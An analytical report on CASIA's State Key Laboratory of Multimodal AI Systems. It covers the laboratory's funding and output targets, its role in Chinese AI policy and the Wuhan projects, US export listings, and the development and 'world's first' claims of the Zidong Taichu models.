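# CASIA's multimodal AI laboratory and its place in China's AI research system

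## What the laboratory is and how it is funded

The State Key Laboratory of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Systems (MAIS) in Beijing is part of the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA). It works on computer vision, speech, language and robotics. "Multimodal" systems handle more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. The laboratory took its present form when CASIA merged two older laboratories. One of them, the National Laboratory of Pattern Recognition (NLPR), was among China's first state key laboratories.

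The Chinese Academy of Sciences is China's highest academic institution in science and technology and runs a large share of the country's public research. Its *2025年度部门决算* (accounts for 2025) list 107 research institutes and two educational institutions. The academy's duties include tasks assigned by the Communist Party's Central Committee, the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Science and Technology Commission.

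CASIA, founded in 1956, is one of the 107 institutes. Its 2023 accounts, *2023年度部门决算*, list three main directions of work: brain-inspired intelligence and robots, multimodal cognitive systems, and systems for decision-making in competitive situations. CASIA counts MAIS among its national platforms, along with a separate laboratory for cognition and decision-making in complex systems and an engineering centre for specialised chips. The institute also develops Zidong Taichu, a family of multimodal models. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Scientists @CAS*, the models have had their own research centre at CASIA since work on them began in 2020.

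A state key laboratory operates within a host institute, university or company. Central government approves the laboratory, evaluates it from time to time and pays part of its costs. The approving body has changed since the 1980s, when the State Planning Commission paid for the first laboratories. The Ministry of Science and Technology now gives approval, and recently approved a laboratory on forage crops at the academy's Institute of Botany. The government has since reorganised the whole system and changed the Chinese title slightly, from *guojia* to *quanguo* key laboratory. English translations use "state" and "national" for both.

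### From pattern recognition to multimodal systems

Planning for NLPR began in 1984, and the laboratory opened in August 1987 with CASIA as its host. Pattern recognition is the study of how machines can assign images, sounds and other signals to the right categories. CASIA's profile *模式识别国家重点实验室* (2016) lists three lines of research that NLPR kept to for nearly thirty years: the basic theory of pattern recognition, image processing and computer vision, and speech and language processing. State evaluators rated the laboratory excellent in 1990 and 2007.

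Some of this work became products. NLPR's research on iris recognition, which identifies people by the pattern of the coloured ring in the eye, led to the company Zhongke Hongba. Mines, banks and police forces used the technology, and it was also used in what CASIA describes as China's first smartphone with iris recognition. Baidu, Tencent, Lenovo and other Chinese technology companies used the laboratory's speech synthesis in their products.

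By 2016 NLPR had more than 200 research projects under way and was publishing over 200 papers a year. Deep learning had transformed its field by then. According to the 2016 profile, the method had rapidly improved performance, but machines still learned less flexibly and recognised things less reliably than people. CASIA had responded in 2015 by setting up a centre for brain-inspired intelligence with NLPR as its core.

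CASIA then merged NLPR with its state key laboratory for complex systems, which studied the management and control of systems with many interacting parts. The exact date of approval is unclear, but it was presumably no later than 30 May 2023, the date of a call for outside research proposals on CASIA's website under the laboratory's new name. CASIA calls 2023 the first year after the reorganisation, and at the end of that year it was still reporting efforts to promote the "deep integration" of the two laboratories.

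*Hong Qiao*, a Shenzhen University staff profile, lists Qiao Hong, a robotics researcher and member of the academy, as the director. She also gives the fullest description of the new laboratory in *人工智能技术应用与社会创新机制* (Qiao, 2023), a set of slides on AI applications for a forum on smart water networks. She puts the staff at more than 1,000 people, including three members of the academy, and describes a closed loop of techniques that runs from perception through cognition and decision to control. A robot arm, for example, has to see a part, work out what it is, choose a grip and then move. The scientific case for the merger is that NLPR was strong in perception, and research on complex systems adds decision and control.

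Qiao also calls MAIS one of the first five state key laboratories approved in AI, and the country's only benchmark laboratory for both AI and robotics. These are the director's claims to an audience of possible partners, and the slides end by offering the laboratory's help with China's national water network. Doctoral students make up more than 45% of the headcount by Qiao's figures, so the laboratory probably employs closer to 500 researchers than 1,000.

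### Where the money comes from

CASIA publishes accounts for the whole institute but not for MAIS alone, so the laboratory's finances largely have to be inferred from the institute's. In 2023 the institute took in 1.26 billion yuan, of which the central government directly appropriated 583 million. Another 648 million was recorded as income from professional work, a category used by Chinese public institutions that, at a research institute, mostly means project grants and contracts.

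The table compares these accounts with the plan in CASIA's *2024年度部门预算* (budget for 2024) and the academy's accounts for 2025. Amounts are in millions of yuan, and percentages are shares of the year's new income, excluding money carried over from earlier years.

| Source of income | CASIA, 2023 accounts | CASIA, 2024 budget | Whole academy, 2025 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central appropriation | 583 (46%) | 305 (31%) | 58,058 (43%) |
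| Earned from research and related activities | 648 (51%) | 659 (67%) | 66,274 (49%) |
| Other | 29 (2%) | 17 (2%) | 10,800 (8%) |
| Total | 1,260 | 981 | 135,132 |

The 2024 appropriation is an opening figure, and ministries can add project money during the year, so the lower amount does not necessarily mean a cut. For example, CASIA received 20 million yuan for international exchange in 2023 but budgeted only 1 million at the start of 2024. The comparison with the academy is more reliable, though the years differ. The academy as a whole also earns slightly more than the central government appropriates to it, which suggests that CASIA's reliance on earned income is ordinary.

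Some of CASIA's 648 million yuan in "earned" income is state funding that researchers compete for, rather than commercial revenue. It includes 78 million in natural science foundation grants and 111 million from the national key research and development programme. Together with the appropriation, these funds make up about 61% of the year's income. The state's true share is probably higher, because the other 460 million or so of earned income may include work for ministries and local governments as well as for companies. CASIA does not identify these payers.

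CASIA's accounts list roughly 447 million yuan, over a third of its 2023 income, only under the broad headings of basic and applied research. According to a note to the income table, CASIA publishes secret items only at that level of detail. Some of the institute's work is therefore classified, but the accounts don't show how much of it involves MAIS.

CASIA's spending shows its dependence on projects more clearly than its income does. Project money made up 85% of the 1.4 billion yuan it spent in 2023. The other 209 million yuan went on what the accounts class as basic expenditure, such as salaries, pensions, heating and building management, and the central appropriation covered 193 million of that. An institute with this structure can keep its permanent staff and buildings through a bad year for contracts, but it cannot do much research.

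CASIA also has little money for research on topics it chooses itself. Its 2024 budget sets aside 32 million yuan for this, about 2% of planned spending. The institute ended 2023 with 1.08 billion yuan in hand, but nearly all of it belonged to unfinished projects, and CASIA must spend that money on the purposes the funders set.

In 2023 MAIS had an operating grant of 4 million yuan from the central government. The 2024 budget raised this to 5 million and listed a second grant of 4 million for basic research. The operating grant covers the laboratory's running costs and "open projects", which are small awards that bring in outside researchers. The second grant pays for equipment and for projects that the laboratory selects itself, with a preference for younger scientists. Together the two grants for 2024 come to 9 million yuan, a modest sum. The academy's laboratory fund received 880 million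 yuan in 2025 for 55 host institutions, an average of 16 million each, though some hosts may have more than one laboratory.

By comparison, MAIS reported more than 700 research projects in 2023, with a contract value of about 400 million yuan. Over 300 were national-level. CASIA does not break the contract value down by year, and research contracts commonly run for several years. Even if the average were four years, projects would bring in about 100 million yuan a year, more than ten times the two grants planned for 2024. The title of state key laboratory therefore brings little money directly. Its financial value must lie mostly in helping the laboratory win projects, and the bodies that award those projects have a large say in what its researchers do.

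### What the laboratory reports about its output

The central government asks for results in return for the operating grant, and CASIA's accounts include the form it used to grade the laboratory for 2023. MAIS reported 306 papers in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, against a target of at least 70, and 164 patents, against a target of 20. It made two technology transfers against a target of one, and created 20 jobs against a target of five. It spent the whole grant, and CASIA gave it 100 points out of 100.

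The form is useful as evidence of activity, because the laboratory published 306 papers in its first year after the merger and the project count also suggests activity. It is close to worthless as evidence of performance against expectations, because the targets were so low. The target was 70 papers for a laboratory that had absorbed NLPR and a second institution, yet NLPR alone had been publishing over 200 a year by 2016, though that figure includes conference papers and so is not quite comparable. The 2024 budget raises the targets for the operating grant to more than 100 papers and more than 50 patents, both still less than roughly a third of what MAIS had just reported.

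NLPR had accumulated a little over 100 invention patents in nearly thirty years, and MAIS then reported 164 patents of all kinds in twelve months. The merger explains some of that increase, and a broader definition may explain some too, but the rate of invention is unlikely to have risen so steeply. The two technology transfers are arguably more informative, since a transfer requires somebody outside the laboratory to want the result, although the form does not include their value.

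The form barely measures quality. Its target for papers specifies journals with an impact factor of at least 3. Impact factor measures how often, on average, other researchers cite a journal's articles, so it is a poor guide to any particular paper. The target also omits conferences, although NLPR's own profile lists the main computer vision conferences among its researchers' publication venues. Two other targets, for academic talks and for announcing results, are given only as "at any time". MAIS has begun to judge its own researchers on a few representative works, which is more sensible, but the form has no place for such judgements.

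None of this is unique to MAIS. The academy gave its laboratory fund 99.8 points for 2025, with 6,711 patents against a target of 2,000, and deducted 0.2 points because some of the budget was unspent. The academy sometimes treats an overshoot as a fault in the target. That year it took half a point off a university research fund that had supported 61 teams and researchers against a target of 30, and promised a more realistic target for the next year. Outside evaluators of one of its grassland research programmes also objected that targets such as "effective" and "fairly satisfied" could not be checked.

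Broader assessments produce lower ratings. In 2025, the academy piloted an evaluation of all spending by 30 of its units. Two were rated excellent, 21 good and seven average.

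## The laboratory's role in state AI plans and among state-backed institutes

National AI policy reaches MAIS mainly through the projects that pay for most of its research. Usually, the State Council publishes a plan with broad goals, then the Ministry of Science and Technology and other funders turn those goals into lists of research tasks. Institutes form teams and bid for the tasks.

### From national plans to research projects

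The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its research goals included general mathematical models for AI, and systems that people can interpret and that handle unfamiliar cases well. In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson (2025) traces later policy back to this plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. Johnson does not describe a role for CASIA in the plan.

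China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up a major research project to carry out the plan. Its 2020 call for proposals, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*, offered 560 million yuan for 22 tasks in basic theory, common technologies, sensors and chips, and applications. The ministry generally planned to support one or two projects per task, which works out at roughly 13 to 25 million yuan per project over three to five years. Up to ten organisations could share each project.

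Bidders for common technologies and applications had to raise at least two yuan elsewhere for every yuan from the ministry. The ratio was one to one for sensors and chips, and the ministry set no ratio for basic theory. A laboratory like MAIS could therefore bid for theory projects on its own, but it would normally need a company or a local government to help fund applied work.

It is unclear how much of this money CASIA won. Qiao's slides list the 2017 plan and the major project among favourable policies but do not mention an award. They also show that, in earlier state programmes, three of the laboratory's researchers were field experts for the 863 programme, which funded high technology, and five were chief scientists of projects under the 973 programme for basic research. Such experts usually advise ministries on what to fund, so the laboratory probably has some influence on the planners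 as well.

The reorganisation of state key laboratories has had the best-documented effect on CASIA, since it produced MAIS. It also brought CASIA into a laboratory that another institute hosts. The academy's centre for brain science in Shanghai rebuilt an older neuroscience laboratory with researchers from CASIA and an institute in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *State Key Laboratory of Brain Cognition and Brain-inspired Intelligence Technology* (2026). The science ministry approved the rebuilt laboratory in January 2025. Some of the brain-inspired research that CASIA had organised around NLPR in 2015 is therefore probably now done outside MAIS.

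In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI+" policy for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption and public administration, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The part most relevant to researchers concerns large models for scientific work. China Daily links "AI Plus" to ScienceOne 100, the academy's AI system for scientists, and quotes the CASIA researcher Zeng Dajun on its purpose. One quotation is weak evidence of a role for CASIA, and it does not involve MAIS. Johnson's example of an AGI centre within the academy is at the Institute of Software.

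The 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026-30, is the first since the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips, as DigiChina's *Forum* notes. It provides for research on new model architectures and core algorithms, and for national computing clusters whose capacity users can lease, according to AI News' *China's five-year plan details the targets for AI deployment*. City News Service's *As China Maps the Future, AI Keeps Popping Up Everywhere* reports that the industry minister has called "AI + Manufacturing" a mandatory goal. The science minister had already promised stronger central design of AI policy, according to Li's (2025) *China to strengthen the development of AI technologies*. None of these accounts mentions a task for CASIA or MAIS. Research on new architectures is an obvious opportunity for both, but it is equally available to every other AI institute in China.

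CASIA has political access. According to its news page, leaders of China's national political advisory body, including its chairman, Wang Huning, made a study visit to the institute in March 2025. A month later, Xi Jinping led a Politburo study session on AI. The visit suggests that senior officials see CASIA as a place to learn about AI, but not that they have given it a national task.

### How MAIS compares with other institutes

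The institutes below all receive state support, but they differ in how independent they are and in what they produce.

| Institute | Legal form | Source of money | Main task | What it releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS | Part of CASIA, a public research institute | Small laboratory grants and much larger research projects | Multimodal AI, from perception to the control of robots | Papers and patents; a separate CASIA centre handles Zidong Taichu |
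| Tsinghua University | Public university | University budget and outside projects | Teaching and research across AI | Papers, models and simulation software |
| Peking University's state key laboratory for general AI | Part of a public university | Laboratory grants and research projects | General AI that combines several kinds of data | Papers, datasets, tests and robot designs |
| Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) | Research institute with university partners | Beijing's government and national ministries | Agents with human-like core cognitive abilities | Papers, a test for general AI and a social simulator |
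| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Non-profit institute | State backing; the mix of funders is unclear | Large models and brain simulation | The Wu Dao models and other research |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research institute with city backing | Largely public; the exact mix is unclear | Large models and ways of testing them | The InternLM family of open models |

State key laboratory status is a poor guide to an institution's importance in AI. Tsinghua's information school lists two state key laboratories, but they cover internet architecture and space-based networks, not AI. Its laboratories for large models and for robots that learn by acting have only municipal status, gained in 2024. Yet Tang Jie, who runs the large-model laboratory, founded Zhipu, one of China's best-known AI companies.

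The institutes in Beijing also share leaders. Zhu Songchun directs BIGAI and is dean of Peking University's Institute for AI. Huang Tiejun, who founded BAAI, is a vice dean of the same Peking University institute, and Tang has been a leading figure at BAAI. CASIA is somewhat separate from this group. Its closest university tie is to the academy's University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, where Xu Bo was dean of the AI school while directing CASIA.

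Qiao's first claim about MAIS, that it was one of the first five state key laboratories approved in AI, is plausible. MAIS had its new name by May 2023, well before the brain-inspired laboratory won approval, and the government approved several laboratories in the field, including Peking University's. But the only source for the claim is Qiao, the laboratory's director, and only the ministry's list of first approvals could confirm or refute it.

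The claim that MAIS is the only one for AI and robotics is weaker. Peking University's laboratory plainly works on both subjects. It reports a robot hand that adapts its grip as well as a person does, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, and a method that lets humanoid robots jump repeatedly. Qiao's wording also shifts, from the only "benchmark" state key laboratory for AI and robotics on one slide to the country's only research institution for the two on the next. The second version cannot be right. The first could be true if "benchmark" is an official label that few laboratories hold, but that would not mean MAIS is the only laboratory working on both subjects.

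### What CASIA and others are building in Wuhan

CASIA's clearest role in a government AI programme is at the city level, in Wuhan. In May 2021 CASIA, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake High-tech Development Zone announced a "general AI platform" for the city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, examines this platform and a project that Peking University began in the same zone in November 2022.

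CASIA and Huawei's half of the work is fairly conventional, consisting of computing power, large models and help for local organisations that want to use them. The Wuhan AI Computing Center opened in May 2021 with a capacity of 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). It hosts Zidong Taichu, which CASIA develops with Huawei and Wuhan AI Research (WAIR). By September 2024 the centre's capacity had reached 400 petaflops, and it reportedly served 300 companies and had helped to develop more than 200 applications. Wuhan University and Huawei, for example, use it for software that interprets satellite images. A trade association counted 995 "AI enterprises" in the city in 2023, but the figure includes businesses that use AI services, most of which presumably don't develop any.

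For its half, Peking University's Wuhan institute, with BIGAI's Zhu as chief scientist, is building what it calls a "large-scale social simulator". The developers fill a virtual city with software agents that represent people, and give the agents values and the ability to act in a three-dimensional environment. They add data about individuals, groups and public services, let the agents interact, and observe the effects on the whole city. Officials could then test a policy in the simulation before applying it to residents. Chen Shuo, who heads a laboratory at BIGAI, has described a virtual society of millions of people. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024 and listed early warning and the monitoring of population flows among its uses.

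Hannas and colleagues fear that such a system would be used for social control. They compare it with the "city brains" that Chinese cities already use to manage and watch public spaces. Zhu rejects the comparison and calls the simulator a general-purpose agent on the scale of a society. The uses Zhu announced are reason enough for concern, whatever the technology is called.

The report's evidence comes mostly from the developers and their sponsors: institute websites, a brochure, speeches, and articles in local and national newspapers. These sources are good evidence of the organisations' existence and intentions, but much weaker evidence of deployment. Hannas and colleagues cite no independent test of the simulator and no city department that relies on it. To show that the state backs the simulator, they quote a 2025 guide from China's natural science foundation, but the passage is about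 realistic simulation of physical scenes and agents and does not mention Wuhan or social governance.

The evidence connecting the two projects is also thin. Hannas and colleagues write that the projects came together at a forum hosted by Peking University's Wuhan institute in October 2024. The forum's title covered both industry and social governance, and the two institutes are in the same development zone. But the report gives no evidence of a joint contract or shared system, or that CASIA spoke at the forum. Its summary names CASIA, Huawei and the Peking University group together as deploying the simulator, which goes further than the evidence in the body. CASIA's only documented role is in the industrial platform, and MAIS has no documented role in either project.

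### Whether China is taking another path to general AI

Hannas and colleagues see Wuhan as the test bed for a route to general AI other than language models, which learn mainly from a fixed stock of text. An AI system that acts in a real or simulated environment could learn from the results of its actions, and so become more capable as more of the city used it. Its developers would build in values to direct what it explores and keep its behaviour acceptable to the Communist Party. Hannas and colleagues expect the government to extend the system to other cities if it succeeds, as it has done with earlier pilot schemes in Wuhan.

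Their case draws on an earlier CSET report, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025), for which Hannas, Chang and colleagues collected public statements by senior scientists, several of them at CASIA. Xu Bo and the neuroscientist Pu Muming suggested that learning rules closer to the brain's could improve or replace backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting a neural network after an error. CASIA's Zeng Yi builds spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons send timed pulses as brain cells do. Zhu went furthest, arguing that simply enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI.

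Most of the others wanted to add to language models rather than abandon them. Tang expected further gains from scale, and Huang wanted to combine large models with brain-inspired systems and robots. Even Zhu described the relationship with large models as symbiosis, in a March 2025 speech quoted in a note to the Wuhan report. Tsinghua researchers built their own social simulator, AgentSociety, from agents that run on language models. The Wuhan report treats AgentSociety as a sign that the alternative approach is spreading. But it is at least as good a sign that the two approaches are merging, and CASIA's own contribution in Wuhan is a large model.

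For the earlier report, Hannas and colleagues also searched for research papers. They found 78, dropped 15 as off topic, and picked out 24 of the rest as work on problems that keep language models from becoming general. Xu is an author of one and Zeng of two. But the 24 also include a survey of hallucination (the tendency of models to state falsehoods) and a study of ways to adapt large models to new tasks with fewer resources. Any company that sells language models would want such research. Without spending figures or a comparable sample from the United States, the search can't show that China puts a larger share of its effort into alternatives. The technical case against language models also dates from around the end of 2024, and the models have since become far better at reasoning.

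The state may direct less of Chinese AI than the two reports suggest. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian analysed more than 6,000 records, up to November 2025, from the registers in which developers must file AI services for the public. Qian found that private companies drive development, that leading developers specialise in different kinds of model, and that local governments compete to attract developers with money. The registers are limited evidence here because they might omit a simulator for officials or a laboratory's research model, and a count of filings is a poor measure of the size of each project.

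Johnson argues that central direction and commercial development are compatible, because the party wants both frontier research and wide use and expects companies to deliver much of each. That is reasonable, but part of Johnson's evidence for a state drive towards AGI depends on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean AGI or merely "general-purpose AI". The earlier CSET report acknowledges this ambiguity. Johnson counts competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui as AGI initiatives, but both were contests for new applications, so "general-purpose" seems the more natural reading there.

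Wuhan fits Qian's account fairly well. A development zone there attracted a large company and two groups of researchers from Beijing, and local officials now advertise how many firms they serve. The central government evidently funds several lines of research at once. CASIA is one of the main places where brain-inspired research continues, but that is far from a national decision to rely on that research for general AI.

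### How US export restrictions treat these institutes

The main US measure against individual institutes is the Commerce Department's Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send a listed organisation the US goods, software or technology its entry covers, and for many entries officials start from a presumption of refusal.

The US government added BAAI to the Entity List in March 2025 because, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2025), BAAI and a Beijing company had developed large AI models and advanced chips "for defense purposes". BAAI criticised the decision and asked to be removed, as Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reported. The outcome is unclear. Removal was unlikely from the start, because the responsible committee can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

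eCFR's *Control Policy* (2026), the US government's online edition of the rules, had no entry for Peking University under that name on 13 July 2026, but it did list Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen. The nearest case at Tsinghua is Zhipu, a professor's company that the government listed in January 2025, according to another Federal Register (2025) notice. That listing does not by itself extend to the university.

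CASIA's status on the US restrictions list is unconfirmed. The United States lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes individually, so restrictions on one do not automatically cover the others. It added the academy's materials institute in Ningbo in March 2025 and, according to the Federal Register (2025), its National Time Service Center that September. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, a separate institute easily confused with CASIA, has been on the list since June 2022 (George Mason University, 2022). The current status of Tsinghua, BIGAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory is also unconfirmed.

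An organisation's absence from the list may also reflect diplomacy. An American interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies in 2025, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing, according to a Reuters investigation cited in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The November 2026 additions included no research institutes; all were companies in South-East Asia that officials suspected of passing AI chips to China, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

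Unlisted institutes still face US rules that restrict exports to China for military users and for certain supercomputers. Some of CASIA's work is classified, and the military rule could apply to any of it that serves the armed forces. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Derek Johnson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commerce Department also moved to restrict sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under a US arms embargo. China is one of those countries, so the change could affect institutes that rent computing power as well as those that buy chips. CASIA's work in Wuhan is probably less exposed than most, because its partner there is Huawei, which makes its own AI chips and has been on the Entity List since 2019.

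## Zidong Taichu compared with other Chinese models

Three organisations other than MAIS make Zidong Taichu, although the model and the laboratory share a subject and a host institute. CASIA's Zidongtaichu Foundation Model Research Center handles the theory, WAIR in Wuhan does the engineering, and a company develops products. Wang Jinqiao connects the three. He is deputy chief engineer of CASIA, head of WAIR and chairman of the company, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese Researcher on Multimodal Model* (2026).

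Wang described the project's history to a business federation in Beijing's Haidian district, which published his account as *【企业风采】更懂世界杯！海淀全栈国产AI，你的专属球搭子来了！* (2026). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, convinced his team that one model could do many tasks. CASIA won a project from the academy to build a large multimodal model, and in 2021 it merged its image, text and audio teams into the new centre. The company was founded in early 2024.

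MAIS's role in this is harder to establish. The main technical paper, from 2021, lists email addresses at NLPR, MAIS's predecessor, for seven of its eleven authors, including Wang. The cover of Zhu Yousong's slides *多模态大模型的实践与思考* (2024) places Zhu at CASIA's large-model centre but still gives an NLPR address, a year after the merger. Many of the model's developers evidently came from NLPR, and some may now belong to both the centre and MAIS. But an email address is poor evidence of who runs a project, and the formal relationship is unclear. Zidong Taichu's successes and failures should therefore be attributed to CASIA, and only indirectly to the laboratory.

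### How the first version worked

*OPT* ("Omni-Perception Pre-Trainer"), by Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021), gives the best technical account of the early design. The model learned from pictures, each paired with a written description and a recording of someone speaking it.

Each kind of data had its own encoder, which turned the input into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. The text encoder split the description into words and parts of words. An object detector picked out 10 to 100 regions of the picture, and the image encoder recorded each region's appearance and position. An existing speech model cut the recording into short units of sound.

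The model then put the three sequences end to end and passed them through a joining module. If T, V and A are the sequences for text, vision and audio, the module's output is

M = CrossEncoder([T; V; A])

where the semicolons stand for joining. The module was a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which lets every item in a sequence affect how the network represents every other item. The written word "candle" could therefore draw on the part of the picture that showed a candle and on the sound of the spoken word.

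Two decoders used this output. One wrote text a word at a time, and the other predicted an 8-by-8 grid of codes, which another network turned into a 64-by-64-pixel image. The model could not yet produce sound.

Liu and colleagues trained it with tasks at three levels:

- **Token:** They hid 15% of the words, image regions or sound units, and the model had to fill the gaps from everything that remained. For words, training minimised −log P(hidden words | other words, picture, sound), which is small when the model gives the correct words a high probability.
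- **Modality:** They removed whole kinds of data at random, each with a probability of 0.3 but never all three at once, and the model had to rebuild the text or the picture. This prepared it for users who supply only a photograph or only a recording.
- **Sample:** They swapped one or two parts of an example with parts from other examples. The model had to say whether all three parts belonged together, only one pair did, or none.

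The main training set had 641,716 examples. In a test of labelling pictures, the full model scored 58.1 out of 100. The score fell to 50.7 without the sample-level task and to 51.0 without the modality-level tasks, so both helped. On spoken descriptions from the same collection, the model got 31% of words wrong, against 47% for the best of three existing speech systems. Those systems had not been trained on this collection, which gave the new model an advantage. Adding the picture lowered its error rate by about one more percentage point. On questions about images, where there were stronger rivals, it scored slightly below the best of them.

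These were good results for a research model in 2021, but they came from a model with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). The joining module had the dimensions of BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million parameters, and the whole system probably had well under a billion. Liu and colleagues trained it on four Nvidia chips. The paper explains the idea behind Zidong Taichu, but there is no comparable public account of the large version that CASIA announced the same month.

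### Huawei's role and the later versions

CASIA trained the large version on Huawei's Ascend 910A chips, using MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training neural networks. By Wang's account, the work was miserable. MindSpore had so few users that the team could hardly tell whether a line of code had run correctly. Chips overheated and storage connections failed, so the team saved its progress every two hours and kept someone watching the servers.

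CASIA probably chose Ascend because the academy's project was specifically for a model on Chinese chips and software. Wang says that Ascend was the only option because supplies of Nvidia's A100 to China were restricted. That is doubtful for 2021, since Alibaba and Tsinghua used 128 A100s for a model that spring and US export controls on the most powerful chips did not begin until October 2022.

Version 2.0, released in June 2023, added video, sensor signals and 3D point clouds, which record the shape of objects as sets of points (Chinese Academy of Sciences, 2023). Xu Bo, then CASIA's director, explained in MindSpore's *Zidong Taichu 2.0* that factories need to process readings such as temperature and pressure, and hospitals need to combine scans with test results. One early use was a brain surgery robot that combines vision and touch. Ascend chips at the Wuhan centre supplied the computing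 power. According to MindSpore's *From Perception to Cognition*, the developers also opened a version for text, images and speech in May 2023, but it had 3.8 billion parameters rather than 100 billion.

Version 3.0 followed in November 2024. China Daily's *'Zidong Taichu' multimodal model 3.0 launched at OVC* (2024) mentions better algorithms, data processing and training, but gives no figures. Wang describes the main advance as reasoning across different kinds of data. Version 4.0, in use by autumn 2025, could enlarge, rotate or shift an image while working out what it showed. It could also answer questions about three-hour videos, according to Hubei Daily's *百家公司机器人排队入学* (2025). In the same article, Wang compared its ability to that of a university student.

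On 15 September 2026 the company released the latest version, ZDTaichu5.0-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters for understanding physical space, aimed largely at robots. Zhao (2026) reported in *六款大模型上线国家超算互联网AI社区* that it combines two existing models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B for language and C-RADIOv4-H, from a family of models that Nvidia develops, for vision. Qwen3.5-9B's licence allows such reuse, and that model could already handle images as well as text. CASIA and its partners presumably worked out how to connect the parts and did the further training on spatial tasks.

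This is a sensible way to build a small model, and at least four of the six Chinese releases in Zhao's article start from another developer's model. But an American company made the visual part of Zidong Taichu, which weakens the claim that the model is entirely Chinese. Zhao lists only text, images and video as inputs, omitting sound, which set the first version apart.

### Whether it was the "world's first"

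The developers and the Chinese press often call Zidong Taichu the world's first multimodal model with 100 billion parameters. The other main candidates are M6, from Alibaba and Tsinghua, and WuDao 2.0, from BAAI. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) surveys 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022, including all three.

M6, which handled text and images, came out in March 2021 with 100 billion parameters. Zidong Taichu's developers date its launch to July 2021, and Ding and Xiao date it to September. M6 was the earlier multimodal model on either date, if a model that handles only two kinds of data counts as multimodal.

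M6, however, was a "mixture of experts", a model in which each piece of input passes through only some of the parameters. Its total parameter count therefore overstates how much of the network is active at any moment. Someone who counted only active parameters could reasonably exclude M6, but they would then need an active count for Zidong Taichu, and none is documented. Ding and Xiao do not mark Zidong Taichu as a mixture of experts, but they give no details of its architecture either.

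WuDao 2.0 is a weaker rival to Zidong Taichu than its advertised size of 1.75 trillion parameters suggests. Ding and Xiao found that it was a series of separate models and that no paper clearly describes one of that size. Its image generator had 4 billion parameters, and its WenLan model for images and text had 5.3 billion. M6, which was also part of the release, is the only model in it known to challenge CASIA's claim.

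| What counts | First to 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Text and images, all parameters | M6, March 2021 |
| Text, images and sound, all parameters | Zidong Taichu, July 2021 |
| Only parameters active on each input | Unclear |
| Multimodal, on Chinese chips | Zidong Taichu, July 2021 |

The academy's 2026 version of the claim specifies text, images and audio, and is probably right, because no other model in Ding and Xiao's survey combines all three at that size. China Daily's version omits the data types and is wrong. MindSpore's English page overstates the size as "hundreds of billions", probably a mistranslation of the Chinese *qianyi*, which means 100 billion. Being first on Chinese chips is also a narrower achievement than it sounds, because Huawei had already used Ascend chips in April 2021 to train PanGu-α, a text model twice as large.

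### Where it stands in 2026

Even in 2021, Zidong Taichu stood out more for its range of data and its hardware than for its results. Ding and Xiao list benchmark results or comparisons for most of the 26 models in their table, but for Zidong Taichu they list neither a score nor how much computing its training used. The public also couldn't use it in January 2023, when Ding and Xiao applied for access to the models that were available.

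The gap in size has since become very large. The table below compares ZDTaichu5.0-9B with some of the largest current open models, using figures from Turing Post's *Which Chinese LLM Is Best in 2026?* and Zhao. The last column gives each developer's best score for an open model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between pairs of answers. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) lists the top 25 as of December 2025, so the scores belong to older models than those named in the table.

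| Developer | Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights | Arena score, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA and partners | ZDTaichu5.0-9B | 9 billion | About 9 billion | Open | Not in the top 25 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion | 95 billion | Open | 1427 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | Open | 1426 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Open | 1438 |
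| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | Open | 1442 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Intern-S2 | Unclear | Unclear | Open | Not in the top 25 |

"Open" means anyone can download the weights, the learned values of the parameters, though some of the licences set conditions. Kimi K3 has about 300 times as many parameters as ZDTaichu5.0-9B, but only about 12 times as many are active at once, and the second ratio is a better guide to the cost of running the models. A robot may well need the smaller model, because it has to react quickly and has limited room for chips. For use in robots, ZDTaichu5.0-9B's closer competitors are Qwen3.5-9B itself and MiniCPM-o 4.5, another Chinese model with 9 billion parameters, which handles speech as well as vision.

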